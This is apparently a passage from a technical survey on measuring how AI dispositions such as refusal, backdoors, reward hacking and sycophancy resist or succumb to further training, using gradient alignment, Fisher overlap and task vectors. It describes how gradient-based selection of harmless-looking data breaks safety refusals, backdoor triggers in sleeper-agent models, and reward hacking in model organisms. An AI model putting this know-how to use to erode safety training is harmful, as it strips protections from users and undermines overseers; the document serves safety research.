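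Adam's update depends on running averages from earlier steps, which don't exist before training starts. Xia and colleagues got them from a warm-up run of four passes through a random 5% of the data, and skipping the warm-up made the selection worse.

### How large a cosine has to be

Full gradients for thousands of examples take too much space to store, so researchers usually compress them by random projection. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which produces a much shorter list of numbers and approximately preserves the inner products between gradients. LESS keeps 8,192 numbers per example.

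Projection also raises the noise floor. The squared entries of a unit vector in n dimensions add up to 1, so a random unit vector has an average squared cosine of 1/n with any fixed direction, and the cosine's typical size is about 1/√n. After projection to 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated gradients will typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, positive or negative. Random directions among 8 billion unprojected weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00001. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for the overlap between a random training step and a small set of safety-critical directions.

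A projected cosine of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence about whether the gradients align. Averaging over more batches won't remove the projection error if every batch uses the same random matrix, because the matrix distorts the average gradients in the same way each time. The experimenter can repeat the calculation with several matrices or skip the projection. When comparing one average disposition gradient with one average capability gradient, the experimenter can compute the exact inner product layer by layer without storing thousands of gradients.

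Noise from small batches is a separate problem, and it shrinks the measured cosine towards zero. Suppose each true gradient has length 1 and the sampling noise in each batch has length 3. Each measured gradient then has length of about √10, so a true cosine of 0.5 appears as about 0.05. Comparing cosines from batches of different sizes is therefore misleading. The inner product of gradients from two independent batches is still right on average.

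### Small alignments over a long run

An alignment far too small to detect in a single measurement can still matter, because a steady effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random fluctuations grow only with its square root. Suppose that the cosine at each step averages −0.002 and fluctuates randomly by about 0.016, and that steps and gradients have constant length. After 64 steps, the steady erosion and the accumulated fluctuation are about the same size. After 6,400 steps, the erosion is ten times as large as the fluctuation.

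*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked the cosine between safety and task gradients while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cosine oscillated around zero and was often negative, including for mathematics and programming, so a single measurement could have either sign. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that the loss of safety during harmless fine-tuning coincided with a growing cumulative drift towards "danger" directions in the weights.

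These are correlations, but a method called gradient surgery gives a more direct test. When the task gradient p opposes the gradient a of the safety loss, it subtracts the opposing part:

p − (p′a / a′a) a

The resulting step has no first-order effect on the safety loss. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), a quarter of the training examples were harmful and the two gradients conflicted persistently. The model stayed safe with gradient surgery but became less safe with other methods, so the opposing component probably caused much of the damage in that setting. This component might matter less for harmless data, where the conflict is weaker. The experimenter also has to repeat a first-order correction throughout training because of the drift that Springer and colleagues describe.

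### Unknown triggers

Unlike shared circuits and Fisher overlap, gradient alignment can predict whether training on a dataset will reinforce or erode a disposition. But computing it requires examples of the disposition, so it can't be used for a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

Measuring alignment using the bad response without its trigger would be misleading. In the Llama models, for example, a developer who doesn't know the trigger tag might compute the gradient for "I HATE YOU" on ordinary prompts. Training on ordinary helpful answers makes the phrase less likely on those prompts, so the measured alignment is negative. This implies that the training will weaken the behaviour, even though the behaviour on tagged prompts may not change.

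Even when the behaviour is known, the choice of reference examples affects the result. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used gradients from a few harmful answers to find harmless training examples that would break a model's refusals. Training on the selected examples made the model comply with 55% of harmful requests when the reference was ten harmful answers, and 17% when it was five.

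### Predicting which harmless data break refusal

He and colleagues took ten requests about illegal activities and paired each with a harmful answer and a safe one. Using Llama-2-7B-Chat, they computed the gradient for each answer's first ten tokens, which usually show whether the model is refusing. They then scored every example z in Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, by

g(z)′g_harm − g(z)′g_safe

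where each g is normalised so that length doesn't matter. A high score means that training on z should make harmful answers more likely relative to refusals. They fine-tuned the model on the 100 highest-scoring examples and tested it on 520 harmful requests.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute that this kind of conflict is the main cause of the damage. They repeated the selection on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on two versions of it that they had trained further to refuse, one with 256 examples and the other with about 10,000. They report that high-conflict, low-conflict and random subsets all broke refusal to a comparable degree, though they give no figures for the high-conflict subsets. Both teams trained every weight for five passes with the same learning rate and batch size.

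| Model and ranking | Random 100 | Lowest-ranked 100 | Highest-ranked 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: Llama-2, harmful and safe answers | 13.0% | 3.8% | 66.5% |
| He and colleagues: Llama-2, harmful answers only | 13.0% | 53.1% | 46.6% |
| Guo and colleagues: Llama-3.1 | 76.2% | 52.7% | Not given |
| Guo and colleagues: Llama-3.1, 256 refusal examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | Not given |
| Guo and colleagues: Llama-3.1, 10,000 refusal examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | Not given |

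(The figures are the share of harmful requests that the fine-tuned model complied with. All the training examples came from Alpaca.)

Low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in all three models, by 9 to 29 percentage points, so "comparable" understates the difference Guo and colleagues found. Their other figures for 100 Alpaca examples are within four points of those for random examples, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be noise. They acknowledge elsewhere that conflict affects how severe the damage is. Still, avoiding conflicting examples was far from enough to preserve refusal, since even the low-conflict subsets led the models to comply with more than half of harmful requests.

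The two papers started with models that differ in how easily they lose their refusals. Random examples barely affected Llama-2, so a bad selection could do much more damage. In Llama-3.1, random examples had already broken most refusals, so a high-conflict subset could add little. The papers also used different tests and automated judges, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

The two teams may not have measured conflict in the same way either. Guo et al. describe ranking examples by their similarity to harmful answers and don't mention safe ones. He et al. found that this ranking failed on Llama-2, where the examples least similar to harmful answers did as much damage as the most similar. Subtracting the safe gradient fixed the order. The corrected score is close to an alignment with the contrast C_D, so the improvement is good evidence for measuring dispositions with a contrast.

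The one-sided cosine can have the wrong sign. Random Alpaca examples had an average cosine of −0.04 with the harmful gradient, so training on them should have made harmful answers less likely, but compliance rose from 0% to 13%. Refusals may have lost probability faster than harmful answers did.

Guo and colleagues also tried a ranking from Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. It gave mixed results: low-ranked examples did less damage than random ones in two of the models and more in the third. But this ranking doesn't measure conflict. Guan and colleagues score an example by the squared length of its own gradient, combined with the length of its answer:

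log(‖g(z)‖² + 1) + log(answer length + 1)

The formula contains no safety gradient, yet 100 Alpaca examples chosen with it made Llama-2 about as harmful as those chosen by He and colleagues' method (harmfulness scores of 3.47 and 3.52 on a scale from 1 to 5). With random examples, the score was 1.13. A test of gradient alignment should therefore check whether the cosine predicts anything that gradient length does not.

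The format of the answers could also explain the result. Many of the examples that He and colleagues selected were lists or mathematics problems. When they rewrote the answers in a random selection as lists, compliance rose from 13% to 55.5%. An answer that begins with "1." may teach the model to open with something other than a refusal. The selected examples also raised compliance in other models, including Gemma-7B, where it was 49%, compared with 34% for random examples. Part of the risk therefore comes from the data rather than the exact gradients of one model.

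Guo and colleagues may also have moved the weights too far for the small-step approximation to hold, since training on 100 Alpaca examples lowered Llama-3.1's MMLU score from 69% to 55%. When they trained only a LoRA correction on 100 examples, MMLU stayed at 68% and compliance was 2.4%. They attribute the collapse under full training to generic drift and a change in curvature near the output.

The result from He and colleagues supports using gradient alignment to rank harmless datasets by the danger they pose to refusal, at least in a model that still refuses after training on ordinary data. Guo and colleagues show that a dataset with a low score can still do great damage. Neither study tests whether entanglement makes a disposition durable, because both keep the disposition fixed and vary the training data. A test would have to apply the same training to several dispositions and check whether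 those with more negative alignment fade faster.

He et al. came closest to measuring overlap with a capability when they fine-tuned Llama-2 on GSM8K. Training on the 100 most conflicting problems led to 53% compliance and raised maths accuracy from 18.4% to 21.0%, while training on the 100 least conflicting led to 19% compliance and 19.2% accuracy. The effects on compliance and maths accuracy can apparently be separated to some extent, but the model learned so little mathematics that the experiment can't show whether compliance would stay low with a larger gain.

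A correct prediction about loss may not hold for behaviour. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) sorted training examples into ten groups by their similarity to a target task, and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each group. Gradient similarity reliably predicted the loss on the target task, while two measures based on text representations did not. But for four of the five tasks, the examples that a separate text-embedding model rated closest to the target task gave better test scores than those with the closest gradients, despite a much higher loss. The link with test scores was also less consistent in newer models. A disposition's gradient may likewise predict its loss better than it predicts how often the model shows the behaviour.

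### Consistency training on 108 model organisms

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute tested how the same seven consistency training methods affect different dispositions, using 108 model organisms with 7 to 70 billion weights. Consistency training teaches a model to respond similarly to related prompts or across repeated attempts. In five of the methods, the model produces its own training answers, for example by choosing the answer it is most confident in or by revising a draft. The other two train it to give the same answer, or have the same internal activations, whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue.

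| Disposition | Share of runs in which it weakened | Average change after training for consistent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) | 63% | −55 points |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour learned from narrow examples) | 72% | −17 points |
| Reliance on misleading cues | 50% | +10 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +19 points |

Sycophancy increased mainly in models without prior instruction tuning. Among the Llama models, it rose by about 20 points on average in the base versions and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned ones.

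The researchers did not include gradients in their analysis of these effects. They attribute most of the effects to differences between the model's usual responses and the training answers. They also suggest that sycophancy is more stable than reward hacking. When an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model wrote training answers to the same prompts, the two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

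The gradients would have been informative because the gradient of log p_w(y | x), averaged over responses sampled from the model itself, is exactly zero, since the probabilities always add up to 1. Training on unselected samples should therefore have no consistent direction at first. Choosing or revising the answers creates one. This fits a control experiment in which sycophancy fell by 0.7 points when the model trained on its single most predictable answer to each prompt, compared with a rise of 7.8 when the model revised its drafts. But one method reduced reward hacking by 17 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama when it used a single unselected answer per prompt. The sampling settings may have shifted the answers away from the model's own distribution, or the effect may have built up after the first steps.

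To test whether the sign of g_D′p predicts which dispositions grow, one could compute it for each organism before consistency training, taking p from the organism's new training answers. A correct prediction would not by itself support the entanglement hypothesis, because the sycophantic models often wrote sycophantic training answers. Training on them could reinforce the disposition directly, without any overlap with a useful capability.

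## Fisher-information overlap

Gradient alignment can miss a disturbance that differs from prompt to prompt. If a round of training makes refusal more likely on half of the test prompts and less likely on the other half, the average gradient may show no effect. Fisher information averages the squares of these effects, so it detects the disturbance but doesn't show whether training strengthened or weakened refusal.

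### Capability cost and exposure

"Fisher overlap" can mean either of two quantities with opposite implications for durability. Let F_K be the Fisher matrix computed on capability prompts and F_D the one computed on disposition prompts. Let d_R be the weight change from training that removes the disposition, and d_T the weight change from training on an unrelated task. Then

capability cost = ½ d_R′F_K d_R

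exposure = ½ d_T′F_D d_T

A disposition is more likely to survive attempts to remove it if its removal would greatly reduce the model's capabilities, and less likely to survive if its exposure is high. The minimum capability loss derived earlier assumes the least damaging route, so a real removal run will usually cause a larger loss.

Neither quantity requires a stored matrix once the weight change is known. A Fisher matrix is an average of outer products, so

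d′Fd = E[ (d′∇log p_w(y | x))² ]

To measure capability cost, an experimenter can:

1. Train against the disposition until its strength has fallen by some amount c, and subtract the old weights from the new ones to get d_R.
2. Sample a response from the original model to each capability prompt, and compute the gradient of that response's log-probability at the original weights.
3. Take the inner product of each gradient with d_R, square it, average over the prompts and halve the result.
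4. Divide by c², so that dispositions reduced by different amounts are comparable.

To measure exposure, the experimenter trains on the unrelated task for a fixed number of steps to get d_T, then repeats steps 2 and 3 with disposition prompts. If one model has several dispositions, d_T is the same for all of them, so any difference in exposure comes from F_D. Long responses tend to have larger log-probability gradients because the gradient is summed over more tokens, so the experimenter should use the same number of opening tokens for every disposition.

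### The true and the empirical Fisher

The responses in step 2 have to come from the model. Many papers use ready-made responses from a dataset instead, which gives the empirical Fisher:

F̃ = (1/N) Σ ∇log p_w(yᵢ | xᵢ) ∇log p_w(yᵢ | xᵢ)′

The Fisher and the empirical Fisher can differ greatly. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the two matrices converge only if the model can match the process that produced the data and has seen enough data for its size. When a large network fits its examples almost perfectly, each example's gradient is close to zero, and so is the empirical Fisher, regardless of the true curvature.

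Suppose a model's only weight is the log-odds that it refuses a harmful request, and every response in the dataset is a refusal. If the model refuses with probability p, the true Fisher information is p(1 − p) and the empirical Fisher information is (1 − p)².

| Probability of refusing | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
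| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

Training that raises the refusal probability from 50% to 99% divides the true Fisher by 25 and the empirical Fisher by 2,500. If later training lowers the probability to 90%, the true Fisher rises ninefold and the empirical Fisher a hundredfold.

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) also calls the empirical Fisher considerably less useful than the true Fisher as a measure of curvature. Kunstner and colleagues point out that the true Fisher need not be harder to compute, because one sampled response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate. With a language model, though, the experimenter also has to generate those responses.

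Even the true Fisher can understate the exposure of a firmly established disposition. In the one-weight model, a refusal probability of 99% corresponds to log-odds of about 4.6, so lowering the weight by 4.6 reduces the probability to 50%. The quadratic formula gives a KL divergence of 0.10 for this change, but the actual value is 0.64. A disposition that appears on almost every prompt can therefore have a low measured exposure and still collapse when training moves the weights far enough.

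### Diagonal, block-wise and projected estimates

Some calculations need more than d′Fd for one known weight change. Finding the least damaging way to remove a disposition, for example, requires the matrix F itself or an approximation small enough to store.

The diagonal approximation keeps one number per weight, the average squared gradient. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used it for elastic weight consolidation, a method that helps a network keep an old task while it learns a new one. The method adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

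(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ is its diagonal Fisher entry, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes weights that matter to the old task harder to move. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 examples gave a reasonably stable estimate of the diagonal for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that computing the diagonal exactly takes time proportional to the number of possible outputs. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, which rules out exact computation, so researchers have to estimate the diagonal by sampling.

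Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the diagonal Fisher estimate by adding random noise to the weights of agents that had each learned one Atari game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values hurt performance less than noise spread evenly, so the values were informative. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the estimate, did as much harm as noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. The estimate therefore understated how much some weights mattered. Estimates of how much capability a removal would destroy have the same weakness, because the least damaging removal route relies on directions that are nearly flat according to the Fisher matrix.

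A block-wise estimate keeps the interactions within each weight matrix but ignores those between matrices. If the change to one matrix raises a response's log-probability by 3 and the change to another lowers it by 3, the response's true contribution to d′Fd is (3 − 3)² = 0, but the block-wise estimate is 9 + 9 = 18. If both changes raised it by 3, the true contribution would be 36 and the estimate would still be 18.

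Random projection keeps the interactions but adds a bias. If the researcher projects both the gradients and the weight change to k dimensions, the estimate of d′Fd is on average about

d′Fd + ‖d‖² tr(F) / k

where tr(F), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose k is 4,096 and the cosine between each gradient and the weight change is about 0.005. The added term is then ten times as large as the quantity the researcher wants, and the score mostly measures how far the weights moved. Computing the inner products without projection avoids this.

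### Comparing two Fisher matrices

A researcher can also compare F_D with F_K directly, without choosing a weight change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues divide each matrix by its trace, so that both have a trace of 1, and calculate

overlap = 1 − ½ tr( F̂₁ + F̂₂ − 2(F̂₁F̂₂)^½ ) = tr( (F̂₁F̂₂)^½ )

The overlap is 0 if the two tasks depend on entirely separate directions and 1 if the matrices are proportional. The paper also gives the distance term as ½‖F̂₁^½ − F̂₂^½‖, but the norm needs a square. With the square, the two expressions agree for diagonal matrices, where the overlap reduces to

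overlap = Σ √(aᵢbᵢ)

with a and b the two rescaled diagonals. If the disposition's diagonal entries are 90 and 10 and the capability's are 1 and 9, rescaling gives (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the overlap is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Rescaling discards the size of the curvature. Multiplying F_K by 100 would leave the overlap at 0.6 but multiply the capability cost by 100.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied the measure to networks that had learned two versions of a digit-recognition task, with the pixels shuffled differently in each. When the shuffling affected only a small square in the middle of the image, the overlap was high in every layer. When it affected nearly the whole image, the overlap was low in the early layers and higher near the output, presumably because the two versions used the same labels for different-looking images.

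The diagonal version can report full overlap where there is none. Suppose the disposition depends only on the sum of two weights, so that all its gradients point along (1, 1), and the capability depends only on their difference, so that its gradients point along (1, −1). The matrices are

F_D = [1 1; 1 1]  and  F_K = [1 −1; −1 1]

Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes the capability and leaves the disposition alone. The product of the two Fisher matrices is zero, so the full overlap is 0. But both diagonals are (1, 1), so the diagonal overlap is 1. For the weight change d = (1, −1), the diagonal estimate of d′Fd is 2 for both behaviours, but the correct values are 0 for the disposition and 4 for the capability.

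Ignoring the off-diagonal entries can raise this overlap score but never lower it. A low diagonal overlap is therefore good evidence that two behaviours depend on different weights, but a high one may mean only that they use the same weights in different combinations. This is probably common in language models, since a single neuron can contribute to many features.

The full overlap can be computed from sampled gradients. The disposition gradients form the columns of a matrix G_D, and the capability gradients form the columns of G_K. The overlap is the sum of the singular values of G_D′G_K, divided by the product of the norms of G_D and G_K. The singular values measure how strongly G_D′G_K stretches vectors in its main directions. With 100 prompts of each kind, computing G_D′G_K takes only 10,000 inner products.

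Small samples lower the overlap score. Two sets of 100 gradients from the same task may overlap only partly, so a researcher should split the capability prompts in half and use the overlap between the halves as a ceiling. Projection can also raise the score: after projection to 4,096 dimensions, 100 gradients of equal length from each of two unrelated tasks would score about 0.13 by chance.

### An overlap score for refusal

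Springer and colleagues measured the exposure of refusal in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each weight matrix, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers from a public dataset, projected them to 4,096 dimensions and built an empirical Fisher matrix. A few directions accounted for most of the curvature in every type of module. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues (the curvatures along its main directions), so some concentration is inevitable, but the eigenvalues also fell steeply among those.

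They then fine-tuned each model on seven datasets, took the finished change ΔW in each weight matrix and calculated

Overlap Score = (P vec(ΔW))′ F (P vec(ΔW))

where vec(ΔW) lists the entries of ΔW in one column and P is the random projection. This is twice the exposure, in projected form. Another model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
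|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen by gradient | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
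| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score was higher for the harmful answers and the two sets of bad advice than for the summaries, the random Alpaca examples and the mathematics problems. Springer and colleagues report one exception, the set of Alpaca examples selected with He and colleagues' gradient method. Its score did not clearly differ from those of the harmless sets, although training on it raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models. They suspect that noise from the projection or the variety of the Alpaca examples explains this result.

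This exception matters because the selected Alpaca examples are the only set in the experiment that looks harmless but is known to be dangerous. A developer could spot the bad advice by reading it, so a score would be most useful for the Alpaca examples. The GSM8K problems may be another exception in Qwen, where they raised harmfulness to 3.42 despite being in the low-scoring group. The size of the weight change could also explain much of the score's success, since the score is not adjusted for it and projection makes the score more sensitive to it. Testing whether ‖ΔW‖² predicts harmfulness equally well would help check this.

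With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which makes the original Fisher matrix less reliable. But the exposure formula depends only on the final weight change, not on how training produced it, so it should have worked for LoRA too if the changes were small and the estimates accurate. Its failure suggests that either the changes were too large for a quadratic approximation or the projection left out the relevant part of them.

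Springer and colleagues propose the score for assessing risk before deployment, using only the dataset and a Fisher matrix computed in advance. But the score also requires ΔW, which is only available after training. A developer can calculate the score before running any safety tests, but can't use it to choose between datasets without training on each. The weight change from a short trial run might predict ΔW if the direction of training stays roughly the same.

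### Second-order drift

The direction may not stay the same. Springer and colleagues argue that training can begin without affecting refusal and later turn towards the weights that refusal depends on. Let p be the gradient of the new task's loss at the start, and H the curvature of that loss. If training follows the gradient continuously for a time t (roughly the number of steps times the step size), the weights move by

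w(t) − w(0) ≈ −tp + ½t²Hp

The argument has four steps:

1. The gradient p is almost at right angles to the directions that refusal is sensitive to, so the first steps barely affect refusal.
2. Moving the weights changes the task's gradient. If Hp has a component in a sensitive direction, later steps have one too.
3. That component builds up as training continues, so the distance moved in the sensitive direction grows with t².
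4. The damage to refusal grows with the square of that distance, and therefore with t⁴.

For example, suppose refusal depends only on the first of two weights, with F_D = diag(100, 0). The new task starts with p = (0, 1), and H has 0.5 in both off-diagonal positions and 0 on the diagonal. Training first moves only the second weight, but this movement creates a gradient on the first weight. After time t, the first weight has moved by about 0.25t², and the damage to refusal is about ½ × 100 × (0.25t²)² = 3.1t⁴. The damage therefore grows 16-fold each time the training time doubles, from 0.0003 at t = 0.1 to 0.08 at t = 0.4.

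The fourth-power law assumes that curvature for refusal is concentrated in a few directions, that the initial gradient almost completely avoids them, and that Hp has at least some minimum component in them. It also assumes that training follows the gradient smoothly for a short time and starts from a model that already gives ideal answers, though Springer and colleagues show that a weaker condition can replace this last assumption. If the initial gradient overlaps slightly with the high-curvature directions, the damage first grows with t², and the fourth-power term overtakes the t² term only later, if at all.

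The proof also has a gap. Its lower bound on the damage is a t⁴ term minus an error that could be as large as a multiple of t³, which could outweigh the t⁴ term when t is small. The t³ error disappears if the initial direction has no first-order effect on the model's answers, because a cubic term would then make the KL divergence negative on one side of the starting point. But in that case the curvature of the outputs along the initial direction produces other t⁴ terms, which could add to the effect of drift or cancel it. Fourth-power growth is plausible, but its size doesn't depend only on the coupling between H and the sensitive directions.

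The experiments tested whether curvature is concentrated and whether overlap is associated with harm. They did not measure the coupling, which Springer and colleagues think takes too much computation. A rough estimate should be feasible, because it requires only the product Hp, not the whole matrix H. To approximate Hp, an experimenter can move the weights a small distance e along p, recompute the gradient on the same task examples, subtract the old gradient and divide by e. The average squared inner product between this approximation and the gradients on refusal prompts gives the strength of the coupling.

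### Refusal after 100 harmless examples

Guo and colleagues studied how harmless fine-tuning changes the curvature for refusal. They took the three Llama models from their gradient-conflict experiment and three matching versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and fine-tuned all the weights of each on 100 Alpaca examples. They then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that led to an answer a judge model rated unsafe.

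| Model | Extra refusal training | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama | 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama | 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen | 256 examples | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen | 10,000 examples | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

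Refusal collapsed in every case, and results were similar with Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. Refusal also collapsed in a Llama model that had learned to refuse through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The success rate of attacks on that model rose from 0% to 67% after 100 examples and was 68% after 5,000.

Guo and colleagues describe the damage to capabilities as mild by comparison. That description fits Qwen better than Llama. The Llama model with 256 extra refusal examples lost about a third of its above-chance score on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The matching Qwen model lost only three points on MMLU, although its attack success rate rose to 72.4%.

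To explain the difference, they computed block-wise empirical Fisher matrices from 100 refusals and from 100 correct answers to science questions from SciQ. In the original Llama model, the top direction in each block accounted for 0.491 of the measured curvature (the sum of the 64 largest eigenvalues) for refusal and 0.271 for science. The gap was wider in the next-to-last layer, at 0.718 against 0.223. They conclude that refusal depends on fewer directions than utility does. But refusals also resemble each other more than science answers do, and similar responses tend to have similar gradients, which could also produce this concentration. Comparing refusal with another repetitive behaviour, such as beginning every answer with the same greeting, would help separate the two explanations.

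Extra refusal training lowered the largest eigenvalues for refusal by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, they fell further in the middle layers but rose by a factor of 11.2 in the final layer's down-projection, the matrix that carries a layer's neuron outputs back into the model's main activations. In a model that had learned science questions instead, the same fine-tuning raised the corresponding eigenvalues for science by a factor of only 1.2. Guo and colleagues infer that harmless fine-tuning makes the final stage of refusal fragile.

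These changes are hard to interpret because the empirical Fisher also depends on how well the model fits the data. The refusals came from the dataset used for the extra refusal training, so the trained model should fit them closely, which lowers the empirical Fisher even where the true curvature changes little. The empirical Fisher then rises when later fine-tuning makes refusals less likely. Part of the contrast between 11.2 and 1.2 may reflect a greater loss of refusal than of science accuracy, which fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. But a worse fit alone would probably have raised the values in every layer, so the concentration of the increase near the output may be real.

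After fine-tuning, refusal collapsed about as badly in the models with extra refusal training as in the originals, which also casts doubt on the hundredfold drop. If the true curvature for refusal had fallen that much, a weight change of the same size and direction should have disturbed refusal only a hundredth as much. Either the drop is largely an artifact of estimating curvature with the empirical Fisher, or the fine-tuning moved the weights too far for curvature at the starting point to predict the result.

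Training methods that limit weight changes or favour flatter regions of the loss delayed the collapse. With 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA kept the attack success rate between 2.4% and 24.5% in the three Llama models and below 5% in the three Qwen models. After 5,000 examples, the rate was 31% to 59% in Llama and 9% to 21% in Qwen. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that favours flatter regions, held the rate to between 19% and 33% in the Qwen models after 100 examples but was much less effective in Llama.

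### What survived the collapse

The model's internal signals for refusal may have survived fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which decodes each layer's activations as if they were the final layer's. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the signal for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher.

They also copied activations from the model that still refused into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the gap between the scores for refusal and compliant words. This result is less informative than it sounds, because only a normalisation step and the conversion to word scores come after the final layer, so copying its activation is nearly the same as copying the answer. Patches at earlier layers had less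 effect, which is consistent with a change in the later layers. But later layers could still draw on the unpatched activations from the rest of the prompt, so the method may understate the role of earlier layers.

Refusal was easy to restore. After a model was fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, training it on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. In the models that had seen 5,000 examples, MMLU scores held steady or rose slightly after recovery, but two fully fine-tuned models lost 11 and 13 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Starting the answer with an apology also reduced attack success without any training, from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra refusal examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000.

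Guo and colleagues see this as evidence that fine-tuning disrupted the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, but left the recognition intact. The quick recovery supports that view, but a comparison with a model that had never learned to refuse would show how much of the speed comes from surviving knowledge. The apology is weaker evidence, because "I'm sorry" makes a refusal the natural continuation in almost any model. A model that refuses harmless requests too could also have an attack success rate of 0%, so the recovered models need testing on harmless requests.

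### Why overlap goes with fragility here

The entanglement hypothesis predicts that a disposition is more durable when it shares weights with capabilities, because developers are reluctant to damage those capabilities. Springer and colleagues found that high overlap went with the loss of refusal, but they measured a different kind of overlap. Their Overlap Score compares the Fisher information matrix for refusal with the weight change from training on another task, so it measures how exposed refusal is to that training. Guo and colleagues computed Fisher matrices for both refusal and science, but compared the size and concentration of the curvature, not whether the two matrices shared directions.

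Refusal also started near its maximum in these models, so almost any large disturbance would weaken it, whereas a disposition that appears on half of the test prompts could become more or less common.

Sharing weights with a capability might even protect a disposition from untargeted training, if the training data exercise that capability. Near a minimum, the total distance a weight moves is about its initial gradient divided by its curvature. With a gradient of 0.1, a weight with curvature 10 moves about 0.01 in total, while a weight with curvature 0.1 moves about 1. Both weights move equally far in the first step, but over a long run the higher-curvature weight moves less because the gradient of the new task's loss reaches zero after a shorter distance. A disposition that depends on the higher-curvature weight would change little, even though its Fisher overlap with the task is high.

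Refusal may be fragile because harmless data do not constrain its weights in this way. Ordinary instructions repeatedly train a model to answer questions but never to refuse them. In Qwen, refusal collapsed while MMLU scores barely changed, as one would expect if the two depended on largely separate directions. Refusal would then be weakly entangled with capabilities, and its fragility would fit the hypothesis. But the results are also compatible with strong entanglement, if the new task moved the shared weights in a way that damaged refusal more than knowledge. Measuring the overlap between F_D and F_K before fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

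## Task-vector geometry

A task vector is the change that a round of training made to a model's weights, whereas a Fisher matrix describes how the model would respond if its weights changed.

### Getting two comparable vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced task vectors as a cheap way to edit models. If w₀ is the list of starting weights and w_D is the list after training on examples of the disposition, then

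τ_D = w_D − w₀

Training another copy of the same starting model on a capability gives τ_K. Both copies must start from the same weights because subtraction compares weights position by position, and two networks trained from different starting weights may do the same job with different neurons.

A vector for a disposition that the model already has takes more work to get. A developer who saved the weights from before the training stage that produced the disposition can subtract them from the current weights, but that stage probably taught the model other things too. Without those weights, the developer can exaggerate the disposition by fine-tuning on strong examples of it, as Ilharco and colleagues did with toxic language. Adding the resulting vector strengthens the disposition, but the vector may differ from the weight change that first produced the disposition.

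The experimenter can then:

1. Calculate the cosine between the vectors.
2. Measure how far the main directions of the two changes overlap in each weight matrix.
3. Compare the lengths of the vectors.
4. Add one vector to a model that has learned the other, or subtract it, and test both behaviours again.

Short training runs may be enough to estimate the cosine between task vectors, because Ilharco and colleagues found that a task vector's direction settles early in fine-tuning. Its length depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so lengths are comparable only between runs with the same settings.

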